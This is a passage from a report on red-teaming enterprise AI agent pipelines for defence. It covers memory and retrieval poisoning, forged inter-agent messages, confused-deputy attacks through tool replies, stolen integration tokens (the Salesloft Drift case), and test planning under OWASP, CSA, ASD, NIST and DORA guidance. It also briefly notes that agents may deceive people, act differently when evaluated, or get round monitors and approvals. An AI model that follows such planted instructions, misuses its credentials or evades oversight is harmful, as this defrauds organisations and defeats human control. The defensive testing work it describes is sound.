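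*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion about agents modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. The software that earlier benchmarks used to run their agents left out plug-in loading, persistent memory, scheduled background tasks and access to the computer's command line, so those benchmarks could not test attacks that depend on these features. The paper counts three of its four attack surfaces as absent or barely covered in earlier work. Its own new benchmark is built around those four surfaces, so the comparison was likely to favour it, but the missing features are documented.

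### Retrieval stores and long-term memory

A retrieval store is a searchable collection of an organisation's documents. Software picks passages from it to add to the agent's context. An attacker who gets a false entry into this store, or into the agent's memory, doesn't need to be present when it takes effect. For example, a false note that a supplier has changed its bank details could stay in the procurement agent's memory for weeks before the next invoice arrives.

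Tests tend to miss memory poisoning because they start each attempt with a clean agent. This makes comparisons between attempts fair, but it removes the delay that makes a poisoned memory dangerous. All ten benchmarks reviewed in *Clawed and Dangerous* run in a single session. Only ASB includes memory poisoning, and it measures whether the attack worked, but not whether the effect lasted into later sessions. The review also found that none of 12 defence systems covered memory integrity.

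This gap may be starting to close. *PACE* cites another benchmark, PASB, that tests attacks on how a personal agent retrieves its memories. But few short engagements are likely to leave time for a company to test its own agent this way, because testers would have to plant a memory entry, return later with an unrelated task, and then find and delete everything the agent had derived from the entry.

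### Messages between agents

An attacker who misleads the procurement agent also corrupts the monthly spending report, without contacting the agent that compiles it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers could also alter, replay or forge the messages agents send each other. If agents share memory, a compromised agent can write false information there for the others to read.

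Messages between agents don't pass through the chat window, and the agents may belong to different teams that each test only their own. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, treats memory poisoning and communication between agents as separate risks. A test plan that covers one may not cover the other.

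Published experiments on groups of agents cover only some kinds of attack. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* sorts reported attacks into 32 families and records the kind of system in which researchers demonstrated each one. It lists attacks on shared memory and group decisions in multi-agent systems, but it lists attacks that use poisoned or impersonated tools only in single-agent systems. Nothing suggests that a group of agents would be immune to a poisoned tool, but the survey found no experiments that show how far the damage would spread from the first agent to the rest.

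### Agents inside purchased software

Companies also use agents built into software they buy, such as an assistant in a customer database or a helpdesk. The company supplies the data and often the connectors, while the vendor runs the model and writes the system instructions. A test that attacks the vendor's servers needs the vendor's consent, which the company cannot grant in its own rules of engagement. Even with consent, the company may not see the tool calls or the logs, so it is hard to tell a blocked attack from one that worked but did not show in the reply.

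Airia's *The Blind Spot in Your AI Security* (2026) argues that security teams test the agents they built themselves and put off testing the ones they bought, because testing tools often assume access that vendors don't give. That is plausible, but Airia sells a platform for testing agents wherever they run and presents no data on how many purchased agents go untested. The AI Agent Index gives firmer evidence of a related problem: most vendors publish no test results that customers could rely on instead.

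The vulnerability record for EchoLeak labels Copilot an "exclusively hosted service", meaning it runs only on Microsoft's systems. Customers had no version to inspect and no patch to install, so they had to take Microsoft's word that the fix worked. They could still examine their own setup, such as which mailboxes and documents Copilot could read.

Airia proposes a standard for agents like these: "If an agent accepts prompts and returns responses, it should be testable." For some purchased agents, customers may have access only to prompts and responses. A test limited to these would not have covered EchoLeak's route from an outsider's email to a company's data, which required no prompt from the attacker.

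## What do tests miss about agents' identities and permissions?

Once an attacker controls the procurement agent, the damage depends on what the agent's credentials permit. A test that measures only how easily someone can mislead the agent doesn't assess that damage or whether the company could later work out who was responsible, which depends on the identity the agent acted under.

### Whose authority the agent uses

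An agent can act through its own account, a token that an employee has delegated to it, the employee's own login, or a key that it shares with other software. For a payment, the differences would look like this:

| Source of authority | What the agent can do | Who appears in the finance log |
|---|---|---|
| Its own account | Whatever the account allows, whoever is asking | The agent, but not the employee who asked |
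| A delegated token | What the employee has delegated, within the agent's own limits | The employee and the agent |
| The employee's login | Everything the employee can do | The employee alone |
| A shared service key | Everything the key allows | The key, which could mean any program that uses it |

Security specialists mostly favour delegation. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from an industry group, describes how it would work for an invoice agent. An employee in accounts payable signs in, and the agent receives a short-lived token that names both. The token lets the agent view invoices and propose payments for certain cost centres. Each system the agent contacts checks the employee's permissions as well as the agent's.

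South (2025) observes that agents often act indistinguishably from their users, in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation that the identity-software company WorkOS supported. NIST's *Back to the Future* adds that people commonly give agents their personal or work passwords, and that running an agent on an employee's computer under the employee's account has the same effect. If such an agent paid a supplier, the finance log would show that the employee made the payment, even if she had never seen the invoice.

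Shared keys are worse for accountability. An API key is a string of characters that a program presents to a service, and NIST points out that it does not prove identity, because anyone who obtains the key can use it. If the procurement agent, the reporting agent and an overnight script all use one key, the log cannot show which of them made a payment. The Coalition for Secure AI tells organisations to eliminate shared accounts as a first step, but in the same paper it allows a "crew" of collaborating agents to share one.

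Delegation can also fail between a connector and the service behind it. South noted in October 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised how a connector logs in to that service, so developers often wrote their own solution. The employee's name may therefore reach the connector but not the finance system. South also found no widely used protocol for an agent that serves a whole team. In a shared chat channel, such an agent could answer a junior employee's question using a contract that only the manager may read.

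### The confused deputy in the procurement scenario

An invented procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners shows how excess permissions turn a small compromise into a large one. The organisation gave its agent broad access to reduce friction and checked that access only at deployment. An attacker then took over a minor tool that the agent used. If that tool were a currency converter, it would have no access to the finance system, but the agent would, and the attacker could try to manipulate the agent through the converter's replies.

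An attacker uses carefully worded requests to get an agent to change contracts and approve payments. The finance system confirms that the agent's account is allowed to approve payments and makes the payment. The agent has acted as a confused deputy, and the finance system has worked as designed. The log entry looks like one for a genuine invoice, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that such legitimate-looking records delay detection.

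Delegated tokens would help only partly. A payment system could refuse any request without a token from an employee who is allowed to pay, but an attacker could attack while the agent holds a valid token for a real task. The Coalition for Secure AI gives a stricter sample rule, which lets the agent pay only on behalf of an accounts-payable analyst, only up to 5,000, only to an approved supplier, and only when a risk score is low. That would block a payment to an unknown company, but an inflated invoice for 4,900 from an approved supplier could still get through.

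Insiders can also exploit a confused deputy. In another of the six agencies' examples, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has broad write access, so it does both. The employee could not have deleted the logs himself, and they may have been the best evidence of other activity on the network.

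### Stale permissions, stolen keys and misplaced trust

Some systems check an agent's permissions only when it starts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer-support agent whose owner adds an outside scheduling component without reviewing its access properly. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions. The attacker can then use account-management functions that should require a new check each time, and move to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A tester who examined the permissions just after start-up could find them all correct.

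Static keys, which stay the same for months or years, give a thief more time to use them. NIST says that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Whoever finds the procurement agent's key can impersonate the agent without sending it a message. Safeguards in the model or its instructions don't help because the model takes no part in the attack. Detection software may not help much either, since it usually looks for departures from normal behaviour, and the thief is using a familiar account.

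Agents can also trust one another. If the payment agent accepts everything the procurement agent sends, an attacker needs to compromise only the procurement agent. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that permissions narrow each time one agent delegates to another and never exceed those of the person who started the task. It also warns that two agents together can do things neither could do alone. For example, if one agent can add suppliers and another can pay any supplier on the list, a tester who examines each account separately could find both acceptable.

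### Why neither model tests nor access reviews find these problems

A test of the model alone involves no real permissions. The model either requests a harmful action or refuses, and its score is the same whether the company plans to give it a read-only account or full control of the finance system. Simulated tools don't solve this if they respond to every caller regardless of its permissions, as they did in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiments.

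Conventional access reviews examine permissions but not how someone could misuse them. Typically, a manager checks a list of accounts and confirms that each still needs its access. The procurement agent needs to make payments, so the manager approves its access. If someone later tricks the agent into paying a fraudulent invoice, the payment is still within the account's permissions. A careful reviewer could usefully notice that the agent can edit contracts when it only needs to read them, but the review would not show that a supplier's email or a compromised currency converter can influence how the agent uses its account.

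NHIMG's *Why do AI agents create a different red teaming problem*, trade guidance on machine identities, recommends testing the identity, the authorisation decision and the whole sequence of actions together. It cites a survey by SailPoint, which sells identity software, in which 80% of organisations said their agents had already acted beyond their intended scope. If so, many agents have more access than their jobs require. However, respondents decided for themselves what counted as "intended", and SailPoint benefits from a high figure.

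### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from companies that had connected an AI chatbot called Drift to their Salesforce accounts. The attackers did not manipulate a model, and the same attack could have happened through an integration without AI.

Drift belongs to Salesloft, a sales-software company. Cloudflare, for example, used it to let website visitors contact it. According to The Record, the security firm Mandiant found that an attacker had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June 2025, and later entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and stole the tokens for customers' integrations. Salesloft confirmed in a statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* that the attacker used these tokens to reach customers' data.

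In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a Google investigation, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that attackers stole data from Salesforce between 8 August and at least 18 August. The attackers exported large volumes of data, including records of customers, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched it for passwords and keys to other services. The investigators think these credentials were the main target. The attackers also used tokens from Drift's email integration to access a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Salesforce accepted the attackers' tokens because they were valid, and the attack did not exploit a flaw in its core platform.

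The exact number of victims is unknown. In August, Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. A September article in The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 that had confirmed an impact. The larger figure may include companies whose data the attackers never took, while the smaller one leaves out any that had not finished investigating or chose to say nothing. Cloudflare also refers to "hundreds" of affected organisations, so the true number is probably well above 22.

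Cloudflare (2025) reports that the attacker first logged in to its Salesforce system with the integration's credential on 12 August, explored for several days, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. Salesloft cut off Drift's access to Salesforce on 20 August, but Cloudflare began its response only when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August, 11 days after the first login.

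No prompt typed into the Drift chat window would have uncovered this weakness. To test for it, a customer would have had to put the integration's Salesforce credential in scope and assume that a thief already held it. The customer had no right to attack Salesloft's GitHub account or cloud environment, but it controlled the access it had given Drift. Its testers could have used a test credential with the same permissions to check how many records Drift could read, whether the credential worked from an unfamiliar network, whether a large export raised an alert, and how quickly administrators could disable the credential.

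Such a test could have led a customer to restrict what the token could access, or at least to detect the export sooner, though it could not have stopped the theft at Salesloft. Cloudflare now recommends similar precautions, including minimum access for outside applications, limits on the network addresses they can connect from, and alerts for large exports. Cloudflare does not mention any earlier test of the integration in its account of the incident.

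An agent's credentials are part of the real system, and the Drift attackers needed only credentials to get into their victims' Salesforce accounts. The case therefore also counts against the claim in NHIMG's *Why do traditional red team exercises miss so many AI security issues?* that when an agent uses long-lived API keys, a red team is testing "a brittle credential, not the real system".

### What a test of identities checks

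Published guidance on agent identity is mainly for people who build and run agents, but testers can turn most of its recommendations into tests. The six agencies and the Coalition for Secure AI agree on the main recommendations. The coalition's contributors include people from IBM and Cisco, which sell identity products, so it has some commercial interest in extensive controls. The overlap with the government guidance makes this less of a concern.

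Standards are still at an early stage. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is considering a demonstration project. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public basic questions, such as how to give an agent the minimum access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments but no practice guide yet, so for now each organisation has to decide for itself what counts as passing a test.

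The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key not listed. Testers can build their own list from login records and issued credentials and compare it with the registry. They can also try to connect an unregistered test agent to see whether it is refused. Agents on employees' own computers are the most likely to be missing from the registry because, as NIST notes, local installations are hard to manage centrally.

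Under the principle of least privilege, an agent should have only the access its task requires. In an example from the Coalition for Secure AI, an invoice agent can read invoices and purchase orders and make payments within strict limits. To check these restrictions, testers can use the agent's credentials without going through the model and try to edit a purchase order or exceed the payment limit in a test copy of the finance system. If they tested only through the agent, the model might refuse a request that the account would allow, and they would miss the excess permission.

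Both documents call for permission checks at every request, and the coalition wants these to include checks by the final system that carries out the action. Testers can lower the procurement agent's payment limit halfway through a task and see whether the next payment above the new limit fails. They can also use a junior employee's test account to request something only a manager may do. If the agent does it, it is a confused deputy, meaning that it has used its own permissions to do something the requester isn't allowed to do.

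Human approval needs its own test. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. Testers could place one improper payment among a normal day's approvals and see whether anyone stops it.

The Coalition for Secure AI says that withdrawing an agent's authority should also cancel any authority the agent has passed to others. A useful test would measure the time between the withdrawal and the last action that still succeeds anywhere in the pipeline. Removing one token may not be enough. After the Drift thefts, Cloudflare disabled the integration's user account, revoked its other credentials and removed all of Salesloft's software.

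**Attribution.** An organisation should be able to tell from its logs which agents were active at a given time, what each was allowed to do, who it was acting for, and which policy permitted each action. The coalition calls this the ability to "prove control on demand". It recommends giving every event in a task the same reference number, so an investigator can follow the task from one agent to the next.

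Testers can check what the identity logs reveal by causing a payment and asking the security team to explain it from the logs alone. A good identity log should let the team name the employee and the procurement agent, but not the invoice that misled the agent.

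## What do published guides and rules ask organisations to test?

The main public guides to testing agents are voluntary. Together they cover what an agent is allowed to do, what it reads, which outside components it relies on, and whether people can stop it or trace its actions. Most describe these risks without explaining how to test for them, though the Cloud Security Alliance's guide is the main exception. The strongest legal duties to simulate attacks come from financial regulation, which applies to a bank's important functions whatever technology supports them.

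### Lists of risks and attack techniques

OWASP, the software-security non-profit, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the first three risks as malicious content changing an agent's objectives, the agent misusing a legitimate tool, and the agent reusing or leaking inherited credentials. The fourth is a compromised component from a supplier. Giskard (2025), which sells testing for AI agents, lists the other six as unexpected code execution, poisoned memory and context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

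According to Giskard, each entry has examples, attack scenarios, prevention tips and references. That is enough to help a team decide what could go wrong, but a single entry may need several tests. "Identity and privilege abuse", for example, could describe both the theft of Drift's tokens and the employee who gets an update agent to delete firewall logs. To cover both cases, a team would have to test the credential itself and also send the agent a request from an unprivileged account. A team that did only one of these could still mark the entry as tested.

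MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal, such as gaining access to a system or stealing data. In October 2025 MITRE added techniques aimed at agents, including poisoning an agent's memory, taking credentials from its configuration and sending data out through its tools. A red team can use the technique names to report an attack in terms that defenders will recognise, but ATLAS does not provide a test plan.

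*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, first recommends ATLAS as an up-to-date taxonomy of agent risks, but a later chapter says it focuses on the vulnerabilities of language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. This criticism seems too strong after MITRE's additions. The guide makes the same criticism of OWASP's 2025 list for language models, but not of the agentic Top 10, which it includes as further reading.

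### The Cloud Security Alliance's test guide

The Cloud Security Alliance is an industry non-profit that publishes security guidance and offers training and certificates. Its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide*, released on 28 May 2025, is mainly for red teams, penetration testers, developers and security architects. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Offers Playbook for Red Teaming Agentic AI Systems* (2025) reports that the guide builds on OWASP's AI Exchange and on MAESTRO, the Alliance's own method for working out which threats a system faces.

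An unsigned third-party summary, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, sets out the guide's twelve threat categories, though it misdates the guide to August 2025. "Authorization and control hijacking" covers attempts to take over an agent or extend its permissions, and "goal and instruction manipulation" covers attempts to change what it is trying to do. "Checker-out-of-the-loop" concerns the person or system that supervises the agent. For example, a tester would check whether a payment above the procurement agent's limit is held while the approver is on leave.

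Two categories deal with stored information. "Knowledge base poisoning" covers corrupted reference material, and "memory and context manipulation" includes false memories and data leaking between sessions. "Hallucination exploitation", which is less familiar from conventional security testing, concerns facts that language models sometimes invent. Testers would check, for example, whether an invented contract clause could lead to a payment and then reach the monthly spending report.

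The remaining categories are mostly about the systems around the agent:

- "Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation" covers messages and trust between agents.
- "Impact chain and blast radius" covers how far an attacker could get from one compromised agent.
- "Supply chain and dependency attacks" covers components and services from outside.
- "Resource and service exhaustion" covers attacks that use up computing power or a service's quota.
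- "Critical system interaction" covers physical equipment and infrastructure, which the procurement agent does not touch.
- "Untraceability" covers whether investigators can reconstruct what an agent did.

Each category in the guide has test requirements, numbered sub-tests and practical steps. Many steps involve more than typing prompts. In one, testers compromise an agent and try its credentials on connected systems, and in another they check that logs remain understandable without exposing personal data. The guide divides an engagement into preparation, execution, analysis and reporting.

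It also suggests four measures. The first is the share of attacks that succeed, and the other three measure the defence: the time taken to detect and block unauthorised access, the time taken to contain a weakness, and the number of malicious actions that go undetected.

OWASP's list includes some risks that the Alliance's headings do not. One is human trust, where a supervisor is present but believes the agent, whereas the Alliance's "Checker-out-of-the-loop" mainly concerns a supervisor who is absent or does not respond. A company that planned its tests from the Alliance's headings alone might never check whether a finance manager would approve a fraudulent payment because the agent gave a convincing reason for it. The Alliance's guide is also older than the OWASP list, MITRE's agent techniques and the Drift thefts, so a tester would need to supplement it.

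### Government guidance on adopting agents

The six agencies released their guidance on 30 April 2026, according to NSA (2026), one of its two US authors. They wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry, as general advice with no penalty for ignoring it. It sorts the risks of agents into five groups:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, which makes any compromise worse.
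- **Design and configuration:** the organisation sets the agent up insecurely, for example by checking permissions only at start-up.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, deceives people, or follows an attacker's instructions.
- **Structural:** a fault or attack spreads through connected agents, tools and data.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out why the agent acted or who was responsible.

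In their red-teaming guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations test agents in a sandbox (an isolated environment) before production, run exercises to find loopholes and unintended behaviour, probe for unexpected abilities, and simulate groups of agents. For the simulations, they suggest red-teaming several agents together or chaos testing, in which testers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds.

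Each of the four red-teaming recommendations is a single sentence, and none mentions connectors, data sources or credentials. A company could follow all of them in a sandbox with invented accounts and never learn what its procurement agent can do with its real account. The guidance on privileges and identity is much more specific, so a tester would learn more from the descriptions of risks and controls than from the red-teaming section.

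The agencies also address these four recommendations mainly to developers and vendors. Their advice for organisations that operate agents comes later, outside the section on red teaming, and includes regular penetration tests and red-team exercises "specifically targeting agentic behaviours". The agencies also advise operators to assess whether an agent can get round its monitors, input filters and human approvals, and to test their procedures for containing a compromised agent.

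The agencies recommend using System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering, to decide what to examine. Analysts look for harm that can arise from interactions between parts of a system even when no part has failed. This suits confused-deputy attacks, in which every component can work as designed. The method can help a team choose which interactions to attack, but it does not replace attacking them.

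The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six, returned to the subject in August 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that it urged organisations to use sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls. Once these are in place, a red team would have to test whether they work.

### NIST's unfinished standards

NIST's recent work on agents is mostly groundwork for later standards. In February 2026 its AI centre, CAISI, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three pillars as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST (2026) also describes developing security evaluations to inform protocols and help consumers compare products.

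An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", so an "SI agent" in a recent NIST document is what earlier ones call an AI agent. The centre that runs the initiative is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

NIST's planned control overlays could eventually have more influence than the other documents, because they build on a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies already have to apply. Each overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. NIST published the concept in August 2025, but by 20 October 2026 the project page had no draft of either overlay. Its only draft outline was for predictive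 AI, which covers systems such as fraud-detection models.

In November 2026 NIST published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of attacks on AI and ways to mitigate them. NIST (2026) says the new edition focuses on attacks on agent systems, and has added an index of them. The draft's stated purpose is to give future standards and practice guides a common language, so it may help testers name what they find. It is open for comment until 18 December and could still change. NIST has also started a series of blog posts on identity, and the second is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

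*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) has limited relevance to company red teams. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to organisations that deploy them. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. If a malicious invoice hijacked the procurement agent, the incident would fall outside this definition, but some of the practices, such as checking that monitors work and keeping evidence, would still be useful afterwards.

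### How the documents compare

The table shows where each document covers the parts of a pipeline that tests tend to leave out. The Alliance's row is based on the third-party summary of its guide.

| Document | Tools | Connectors | Data sources | Identities | What a tester gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance guide | Effects of tool calls on later steps | Within supply chain | Knowledge bases and memory | Permissions and inherited roles | Test requirements and steps |
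| OWASP agentic Top 10 | Misuse and unexpected code execution | Within supply chain | Memory and context | Abuse of credentials and privileges | Named risks with attack scenarios |
| MITRE ATLAS | Data theft through tools | Services that tools can reach | Memory and retrieval stores | Credentials in agent settings | Descriptions of attack techniques |
| Australian Signals Directorate guidance | Descriptions, replies and approved lists | Within third-party components | Outside content, memory and company data | Detailed controls | Detailed risks, four brief test recommendations |
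| NIST agent overlays | No draft | No draft | No draft | No draft | Nothing yet |

Neither the Alliance nor OWASP gives connectors their own category. "Supply chain" suggests a compromised supplier, so a team that used either list as its scope could check where an email connector came from but never test the messages it carries.

### Compulsory attack simulation in finance

Financial regulators require some firms to simulate attacks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires firms selected by their supervisors to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. In these tests, a red team uses intelligence about likely attackers to mimic their attacks on the firm's live systems. TIBER-EU, a framework from the European Central Bank and national central banks, sets out a method for this testing. In the UK, the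 Bank of England's CBEST scheme covers similar tests for firms that regulators select.

DORA requires a test to cover several or all of a firm's critical or important functions, and the firm must identify the systems and technologies that support them, including outsourced ones. A bank that used an agent to release customers' payments would therefore have to consider the agent when it set the test's scope. An agent that orders office furniture would probably be out of scope, because the bank could carry on without it.

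This is an inference from DORA's rule on scope. It doesn't show what supervisors expect of agents in particular, or whether any of these tests has attacked one. A bank can ask the authority about this before a test starts, because the authority has to validate the scope.

DORA also partly solves the problem of purchased software. When a test includes systems run by an outside technology provider, the financial firm must take the necessary measures to ensure that the provider takes part. A bank negotiating a contract for an agent can cite this duty, whereas a company that relies on voluntary guidance has only its bargaining power.

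### Do agents need a separate discipline?

The Cloud Security Alliance introduces its guide by claiming that "Traditional red teaming methods are insufficient for these complex environments." The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks "rather than treating it as a separate or standalone discipline". Together, these positions may leave a manager unsure whether to hire a specialist AI red team or give the work to the company's existing security team.

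How far they disagree depends on what the Alliance means by "traditional". *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)* contrasts the Alliance's guide with language-model red-teaming, in which a tester sends one prompt and judges one reply. If the Alliance means this method, the evidence supports its view. For example, Gupta and colleagues found that models often made forbidden tool calls in response to requests they had refused in chat.

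The claim is weaker if it also covers conventional red-teaming, in which a team already pursues a goal across several systems and finds out whether the defenders notice. Such a team would know how to simulate the stolen tokens and large data exports involved in the Drift thefts. Many of the Alliance's tests are also conventional, including checks of least privilege, audit trails and containment.

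The six agencies, too, consider current methods inadequate. They call analysing individual components insufficient and want red-team exercises that target agents' behaviour. They also warn that weaknesses in existing evaluations make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They oppose managing AI risks separately from the company's identity management, monitoring and incident response.

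Responses to NIST's request for information on agent security point to a similar position. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats, and that established cyber security principles still apply but need adapting. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) found a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. The most common recommendation was to combine least privilege, isolation and controls that operate while the agent runs. Its supporters included the security vendors Palo Alto and Splunk, so it partly reflects the industry's view of what customers should buy.

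The two positions are therefore largely compatible. A company could have its existing red team lead the exercise and use the Alliance's categories to add attacks the team would not otherwise try. The team would need some new skills, such as placing content where the agent will read it and repeating attempts because an agent can respond differently to the same request. It would keep its authority to test the finance system and its contacts among the people who watch for alerts, which a separate AI team might lack.

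The guides still disagree somewhat over how often to test and who should pay for it. The Alliance wants red-teaming to become "a continuous function", while the six agencies ask for regular assessments alongside continuous monitoring. Continuous testing would catch changes made between exercises, but it costs more and may need dedicated staff. The Alliance sells training, so it has some interest in a new specialism, and the agencies want organisations to keep using the agencies' own frameworks. A trial in which a conventional team and a specialist team attacked the same pipeline would help to settle the matter, but neither the agencies' guidance nor the Alliance's announcement cites one.

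## How is an agent red-team engagement planned, run and followed up?

An engagement begins with a list of the organisation's agents and ends when someone has attacked the repaired agent again. Published guides divide the work differently but put it in much the same order. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) sets out 15 steps, grouped into planning, attacking, and reporting and improvement. The Cloud Security Alliance's guide has four phases, summarised in Snyk's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2025). OWASP's newer *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* has eight phases, according to NeuralTrust (2026), which contributed to it. OWASP released the manual for public comment, so its details may change.

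The Japanese guide has the most detail on who does what. It has less on agents' permissions than the six agencies' guidance because it covers any system built on a language model. Teams following it would also consider toxic output and fairness, which the procurement agent's owner could test separately.

### From inventory to attack scenarios

OWASP advises organisations to start by identifying every AI system they run, rating each system's risk, and making someone clearly responsible for that risk. It bases the rating on the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and its potential impact. Responsibility for the procurement agent may be hard to assign because finance controls the payments, IT maintains the connectors, and the procurement team may have written the instructions. Testers need one person who can approve the exercise and get the findings fixed, so the company should choose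 that person before testing starts.

The inventory also helps the organisation decide which agent to test first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. By that standard, an agent that pays suppliers ranks well above one that books meeting rooms, because the company may never recover a payment to a criminal.

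Testers then map what the agent can read, call and change. According to Snyk, which sells an automated red-teaming tool, they record the agent's expected permissions, identify the interfaces and data sources to target, and set up detailed logging. None of this work requires an automated tool. The Japan AI Safety Institute adds system and network diagrams, which show how the model's inputs and outputs connect with other components. It also wants testers to find out whether each component is a commercial service, open-source software or the organisation's own work, because this affects what they can inspect and what they may attack.

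NHI Mgmt Group (NHIMG), which runs training courses on machine identities, recommends writing a scope document that lists the agent, its tools, data sources and memory, and the damage it could do. Without that list, the group warns, testing becomes "a sequence of prompts with no security meaning".

The map shows what someone could attack, but not who would do it or why. Google's AI red team starts each exercise by defining the attacker's identity, capabilities and goals (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026, *How Google Does It*). The team then works out what that attacker would target and the steps they would need to take. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests doing this in a group. Testers describe possible attacks, technical staff judge how feasible they are and how far the damage would spread, and business managers estimate the cost. The group then chooses the attacks that are likely to succeed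 or would do the most harm.

For the procurement agent, the group might choose three attackers: an outsider who can only send email, an employee with no authority to make payments, and someone who has stolen the agent's credential. The harmful outcomes could be an unapproved payment, an altered contract and a leak of suppliers' bank details. Testers can check the company's records for each of these, but "the agent misbehaves" would be too vague to check.

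OWASP's *AI security testing* leaves out conventional penetration testing because other resources cover it, so a team that planned from that page alone could miss an attack like the Drift thefts. Google's AI red team regularly works with its conventional red team because real attackers use whatever route succeeds.

### Permission from managers and vendors

The Japan AI Safety Institute wants management to approve the test, based on a proposal covering its purpose, target, team, schedule and cost. The people who carry out the attacks should be independent of the manager responsible for the agent. If they come from outside the organisation, the institute recommends a contract covering confidential information, security measures, subcontracting and liability. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* lists a separate guide to assessing vendors of red-teaming services or tools.

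Managers can authorise attacks only on what their organisation controls, and a pipeline usually runs partly on other companies' systems. Cloud providers publish standing rules on what customers may test. Since June 2017, Microsoft has let customers run penetration tests on their own Azure resources without advance approval, but this exemption does not cover Microsoft's other cloud services. In China, Azure customers still need approval from customer support, and Microsoft asks for at least seven days' notice.

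AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires no approval for penetration tests on resources in a customer's own account, but it has separate guidelines for other security tests. On an older page, AWS counted red-team exercises among these other tests and required customers to submit a request form with a full description of the plan. A company that calls its exercise a penetration test could therefore follow the wrong rules. It would be safer to describe the planned activities to the provider and ask which rules apply.

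Microsoft's rules apply equally to a customer and its hired testers. They prohibit testing assets that belong to Microsoft or other customers, and accessing any data that is not wholly the tester's own. The ban on accessing others' data could complicate tests of a procurement agent, whose mailbox is full of other companies' invoices, but using invented suppliers avoids the problem.

Microsoft may also interrupt an attack, even if it is part of a valid test. If an attack fails, testers should therefore check whether Microsoft stopped it before they credit the organisation's own defences.

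The procurement agent may depend on several more vendors, including the suppliers of the model, the contract repository and the finance software. The Japan AI Safety Institute tells testers to follow each provider's terms of use, avoid overloading its service and ask the provider to collect and share logs. Some vendors will refuse permission to test. The company can still examine its own settings and the access it has granted, but it should record the vendor's part as untested.

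### A copy or the live system?

Testers can attack the live system, a staging environment (a close copy in which developers make final checks before release) or a development environment. The live system has the real defences, permissions and staff, whereas a copy of the finance system might lack the payment limit that protects the original, or its test account might have permissions that the live agent lacks. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that results may differ outside the live environment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. A copy full of obviously invented suppliers could make it easier for the agent to recognise the evaluation.

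If testers use a copy of the system, a successful attack does no real damage. On the live system, the same attack could send money to a criminal, expose an employee's email or leave a false note in the agent's memory that causes a bad payment weeks later. Testing can also slow a live service. If the system learns from its users, the company may have trouble restoring it to its earlier state after a test, so the Japan AI Safety Institute wants testers to discuss this with everyone concerned beforehand.

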